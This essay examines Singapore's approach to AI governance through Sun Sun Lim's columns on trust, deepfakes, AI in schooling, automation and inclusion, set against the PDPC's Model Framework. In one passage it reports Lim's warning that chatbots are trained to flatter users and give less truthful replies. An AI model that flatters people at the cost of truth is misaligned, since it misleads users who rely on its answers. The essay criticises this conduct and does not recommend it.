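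Defenders of the present approach also argue that a voluntary framework does not leave AI unregulated. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang argues that Singapore can manage without a general AI law because it combines existing laws for particular fields, targeted new ones and measurable testing. For example, Singapore's data protection law is binding, and in March 2024 the PDPC published advisory guidelines on how it applies when companies use personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, as NUS Law notes. It is therefore wrong to criticise Singapore's approach as unregulated. But a data protection law mostly governs how a company collects and uses information, so an employer could comply with it and still rank applicants badly.

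Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing Intelligence*, attribute Singapore's preference for soft law and technical tools partly to its attempt to steer between the United States and China. A small state that depends on foreign technology and investment has reason to avoid rules that suppliers find unusual. The director of SMU's Centre for Digital Law replied in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that soft regulation is not neutral, because it leaves private companies to build much of the infrastructure, and suggested that Singapore might need firmer rules in particular sectors. The government had funded a forerunner of that centre to support the council.

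The case for binding rules is strongest where harm is severe and the person harmed cannot choose another provider. A shopper can leave a website with poor recommendations, but a job applicant cannot choose which software an employer uses and usually does not know what it is. Voluntary guidance also puts careful companies at a disadvantage because they pay for tests that their competitors skip, whereas a legal duty would require all of them to pay.

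The main difficulty is deciding what the law should require. Without agreed baselines, a fixed fairness score might force employers to turn away qualified people in one case and permit real discrimination in another. Companies might also aim for the score and stop looking for other problems. These are serious objections to a numerical standard, but the law could instead require employers to compare results between groups, keep the records and offer rejected applicants a review by a person who reads the application. Such a duty seems better for high-severity decisions, with voluntary guidance for the rest. Companies can already use the framework's matrix to identify which decisions are high-severity.

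The government may be moving in this direction. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October 2026 that Teo's ministry was considering more protection as systems become more autonomous. The next day Tan, the former PDPC commissioner and by then a senior minister of state, said that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that in November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents. These safeguards could be legal duties or more guidance.

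## What Lim means by responsible and human-centred technology

In 2026, as ministers discussed safeguards for AI agents, Lim wrote about the fake images and videos that reach people's phones. In a Straits Times column of 30 January, *Fakes are good business, don’t expect AI to stop generating them* (2026), she asked whether it is fair to leave the checking to consumers. Anyone can make a fake in moments, but checking one means looking for inconsistent shadows or garbled text, searching for earlier versions of the image, or seeing whether reputable news outlets have carried it. At two minutes each, checking 100 images a day would take more than three hours.

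Lim attributed the imbalance to engineering and money. Detection tools struggle with satire and with facts taken out of context, and they cost a great deal to build. Sensational content brings platforms advertising revenue, which gives them a reason to leave it up. She offered no figures for her claim that misinformation is far more profitable than the truth. Her main example supports a narrower point, that companies release tools before making them safe. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X then restricted the image features to paying users.

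Lim concluded that without "sustained external regulatory pressure" platforms will put novelty and subscription revenue ahead of policing content. This is the closest she comes in her recent writing to asking for binding rules. She wrote that "policy innovations" may be needed, but did not name a law, a regulator or a penalty.

The Grok case supports a stronger argument for rules than the one Lim made. Her advice to individuals is mostly about how to avoid being fooled, by choosing sources carefully, thinking before sharing and questioning content that looks false. This advice doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a sexualised image. She may never have used Grok, and like the job applicant in the hiring example, she cannot protect herself by switching to another product.

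Since 2023, Lim has shifted some of her emphasis from the responsibility of individuals to that of companies. In April 2023 she described ways to spot deepfakes but cautioned that people would still have to rely on critical thinking, according to SMU (2023). Another of her 2023 columns, *Human or bot? Reveal yourself*, already discussed how regulation and innovation could force AI to disclose its part in making content, according to SMU's summary. In April 2025 she and other academics called for a coordinated global response to the use of AI in child exploitation, SMU (2025) reported.

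### Trust and the fare card

Lim's most detailed account of good design is about paying for a train ride. Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) had planned to finish moving commuters from the EZ-Link card to a system called SimplyGo by 1 June 2024. The Straits Times' *The great communication catch-up* (2024) recounts that LTA dropped the deadline after a public outcry. An EZ-Link card stores its own balance, and the gate shows the fare and the remaining balance. SimplyGo keeps the money in an account and processes payments on central computers. LTA's *View SimplyGo transactions in app and at ticketing machines* (2023) explains that this lets commuters block a lost card and keep unused money when a card expires, but that the gates cannot show the fare.

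Lim (2024), in *Trust*, argued that SimplyGo failed because commuters did not feel sure that each payment had gone through correctly. She drew on the designer Donald Norman, who distinguishes a user's instinctive reaction to a product, the experience of operating it, and later reflection on whether it is useful. People also have a mental model of how a transaction should end. Years of using EZ-Link had taught commuters to expect to see the fare at the end of a ride, but SimplyGo showed it only in an app.

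Her examples of better design are ordinary machines. A drinks machine lights up only the drinks a customer has paid enough for, and the can lands with a thud. Many cash machines return the card before the money so that customers do not leave the card behind. Lim accepted that the common good should prevail if restoring the fare display would delay every commuter by a few seconds, as the LTA said. She asked instead for prompt notifications and a more useful app.

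This explains well why people trust a system, but people can also trust one that does not deserve it. Suppose a gate charges $1.80 for a ride that should cost $1.50. A regular commuter will probably notice if the gate shows the fare, but if it only beeps and flashes green, she will walk away satisfied. Lim wrote that good design makes users feel that a transaction has not disadvantaged them. She did not distinguish signals that only reassure users from signals that let them catch mistakes, although most of her examples do both. The thud of the can, for example, reassures the buyer and is good evidence that the machine has delivered a drink.

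AI systems often give reassurance without any such evidence. An employer can send a rejected applicant a warm letter saying it considered her application carefully, and the letter will read the same whether or not the program treated her fairly. Lim describes a worse case in SMU's *Some chatbots tell you what you want to hear. This is dangerous*, an undated summary of another of her columns. She warns that companies design chatbots to flatter users and keep them engaged. Developers train the models to give replies that users like, which sometimes makes the replies less truthful. She wanted more scrutiny of the goals behind such designs. Together, the two columns suggest a better standard than the first one alone: a company should give people the means to check a system, and their trust should depend on what they find.

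Lim also claimed that only trust wins "widespread and enthusiastic adoption". SimplyGo fits poorly with the claim about widespread adoption. More than two-thirds of Singaporeans were already using it by December 2023, according to *In the case of EZ-Link vs SimplyGo* (2024), an article in the ruling party's magazine, Petir. People may use a system because it is convenient or because they expect to lose the alternative. The outcry does support her claim about enthusiasm, as does Tech for Good Institute's *From Smart Mobility to Trusted Mobility*, a study of AI in Singapore's transport, which found that trust depends on perceived fairness as well as technical performance. But perceived fairness has the same weakness as the green light.

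### Knowing when not to use AI

Lim's case for restraint is mainly about learning. In *How not to use AI is a skill Singapore must master*, a Straits Times column of 21 August 2025 that SMU republished, she wrote that primary school pupils need to learn when and why to use AI, and when and why not to. She reasons that people acquire difficult skills through effort. A pupil who has a chatbot write a paragraph may hand in better work but misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

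She asked something different of each group around the child:

- Parents should choose devices, toys and apps with care, set controls, and balance screens with company and outdoor play.
- Teachers should keep ahead of their pupils, experiment with AI and share what they learn with colleagues.
- The government should work with pre-schools to get practical advice to parents, and technology companies should help pay for it.

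Lim recognised that some families can do this better than others. In research with Jean Yeung Wei-Jun, she found that young children from lower-income families were more likely to spend long periods on devices unsupervised. Parents who work evenings find it hardest to follow advice to supervise more, which is presumably why she wanted pre-schools involved. Among older students, she worried that those who can pay for stronger AI models will have an advantage. She also cited a warning from the American academic Toby Stuart that employers who can no longer judge applicants by their written work will rely instead on connections and pedigree. She proposed widening access to internships as well as to AI.

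In a 2021 article listed by AsiaGlobal Online, Lim also urged parents to be more cautious about using technology to stay connected with their children. In a talk listed in Penang Institute's *Past Events*, she called for restraint in using digital platforms for parenting. But SMU's *Expert's advice to parents* reports a lecture in which she encouraged parents to use the same apps as their children and build trust with them.

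Restraint in using AI is harder at work, because employees often do not get to choose. Suppose an analyst used to write four reports a week by herself, and her manager now expects ten, which she can manage only with AI. She may know that drafting a report from scratch would keep her skills sharp, but she would then miss her target. Lim recognised that skills fade without use. She cited an international survey in which literacy among Singapore's adults began to decline as early as the ages of 27 to 34, and asked businesses, unions, educational institutions and the government to cooperate on retraining. She did not say who should decide when an employer requires AI and a worker thinks it unwise, and her January 2026 advice not to use AI "for everything" does not address this either.

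One answer is for the organisation to set the limits. In NUS's *Living with AI* (2026), a professor named Hahn suggested fixed days or periods in which staff work without AI, and urged organisations to monitor employees' abilities before and after adopting it. The periods without AI would protect the analyst, since her target would have to allow for slower work. Many employers may decline, because they would lose output now while a later employer might benefit from her skills. A university has a stronger reason to act, since it exists to produce skilled graduates. Each school at SMU is working out when in a four-year degree students must reason without AI, according to a commentary by vice provost Venky Shankararaman that SMU (2026) summarised in August.

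### Machines that complement people

On 11 January 2025 Lim published a column about what she had learned from her washing machine about working with machines. According to SMU's (2025) summary, she argued that automation has made life easier but should complement human skills rather than displace them. She returned to the idea in a keynote to more than 200 teachers in Jakarta, which SMU (2026) reported in February. There she used the decline of the Japanese "salaryman", who stayed with one company for life, to show how careers have become less predictable. She asked how to educate young people so that AI will augment them rather than displace them.

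A washing machine is a hard case for this principle. It takes over most of the labour of washing by hand, which few people want back. Displacement can be welcome when the work is drudgery and nobody's income depends on it. Lim seems to accept something like this. In *Sun Sun Lim, VP (Partnerships and Engagement)*, a 2025 interview with Roy Choudhury, she recalled an elderly worker in Singapore who praised a cleaning robot for lightening his load. The robot helped him because he kept his job, but it would have been a threat if his employer had bought it to replace him.

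Whether a machine complements or displaces people depends partly on what the employer does with the time it saves. Suppose ten people each handle ten insurance claims a week, and AI lets each of them handle twenty. If the company still receives 100 claims a week, it needs only five people. AI has complemented those five and displaced the other five. If cheaper service brings in 200 claims a week, all ten can stay. A designer who wants to build a complementary tool doesn't control the number of claims or the employer's decision.

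AI agents make the principle harder to apply. Lim wrote the column when most people used AI for one step at a time, such as drafting a letter. By late 2026 an agent can often plan and finish a piece of work, including programming that would take a skilled person a day. The person then sets the goal and checks the result. This can still be complementary, and employers want people who can do it. Shankararaman reported that 20 industry partners told SMU staff in June they were looking for graduates with a strong grounding in their discipline who can build, manage and supervise agents. But one supervisor may oversee work that once employed several people. Agents also take over the junior tasks from which supervisors used to learn to recognise mistakes.

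Li Jia, SMU's dean of economics, pointed out in a commentary summarised by SMU that a large share of Singapore's jobs is in fields such as finance, public administration and software, where people do the kind of cognitive tasks that generative AI affects most. Khanna (2026), in *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers*, expects some professionals to lose jobs or income and proposes wage insurance, which typically makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

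None of this refutes Lim, who was saying what automation should do, not predicting what it will do. But it does mean that good design and education alone cannot secure that result. Someone who loses a job to an agent needs income as well as new skills, and Khanna's proposal addresses the need for income more directly than Lim's.

### Inclusion in design and use

Lim's argument for inclusion starts with the people who build technology. In *Diversity, Inclusion and the Future of Work*, published on 26 September 2019, she argued that an inclusive future of work requires diversity at every stage of developing new technologies, according to AsiaGlobal Online. Early involvement matters because a company that consults a varied group of users just before launch can make small changes, such as the colour of a button, but probably can't change the data behind the system.

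Diversity makes it more likely that someone will ask the right question. A developer who had taken four years off to raise children might well think of testing how the hiring program treats career breaks. But she could do little about a bad result if she had no access to the company's records, or if her manager wanted to launch on Monday. The company still has to run the test and act on the result, and a team whose members all have the same background can run it if somebody requires them to.

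Inclusion is also the final theme of *Humanising Technology* (Lim, 2025), a collection of 50 of Lim's opinion columns. The book opens with the SimplyGo column, and its five parts cover AI ethics, design and big data, digital parenting, education, and social inclusion. Lim told Roy Choudhury that one of its concerns is that technology should include people and not exclude or exploit them.

She also gave him two examples of how AI could make public services more inclusive. Chatbots could help residents apply for subsidies or housing in several languages at any hour, and data systems could find people who need support before they ask for it. The second idea is in tension with her 2018 worries about who holds data on whom. To find a struggling family that has not applied for help, an agency may have to combine records of the family's income, housing and schooling, and the state would then watch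 its poorest residents most closely. Lim said such systems must be fair, accountable and explainable, with "robust oversight by humans in the loop". Such oversight would help if the humans can correct the system, but the family would also need to know which records the agency used.

### How her idea compares with the Model Framework

Those conditions are close to the Model Framework's principles, and Lim shares its human-centric aim of putting people's well-being and safety first. In Jakarta she said that ethics should be innovation's "compass" rather than a brake, and IMDA has similarly argued that responsible practice helps the industry grow. Officials also use "human-centric" more loosely. Tan (2022), in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How*, spoke of making machines "more user friendly" through human-centric design, which is closer to what Lim wanted from SimplyGo.

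The PDPC wrote for a company deciding how to use AI, whereas Lim usually starts with a family, a pupil or a commuter, and with harm that builds up over months of ordinary use. In Jakarta she warned about toys containing chatbots, which can use what a child says to engage the child in manipulative ways. A toy might, for example, answer every goodbye with a plea to stay. Each plea is trivial, so a company that rated the harm of each one separately would see no need for human involvement. But if the pleas kept a child playing for ten extra minutes a day, they would take up about 60 hours a year. The company could use the PDPC's matrix to catch this, but only if it rated the combined harm of the pleas over the year.

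Lim's view of education implies a further kind of harm, which the framework's principles do not capture well. A homework chatbot could be accurate, explain every step and treat all pupils alike, and a pupil who relied on it could still fail to learn algebra. The harm comes from using the chatbot for that task, so a company that tests only the chatbot's outputs will not find it.

Lim concentrates on harms of this everyday kind. In the January 2026 column she mentioned malware that can evade detection by itself, but only as one of the predictions for the new year, before turning to fakes. She does not discuss catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI in the columns, interview and talks described here. Because these are about fare cards, schools and misinformation, the omission does not show what she thinks about those dangers.

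For a manager with a product to launch, the framework is more practical than Lim's ideas because it offers a procedure, while she mostly offers aims and examples. She came closest to a procedure when she told Roy Choudhury that, with an unlimited budget, she would start a laboratory where citizens, teachers and community groups would design public services with officials and engineers, then test them in pilots. Such a trial might have shown the LTA, before it set a deadline, how much commuters wanted to see the fare.
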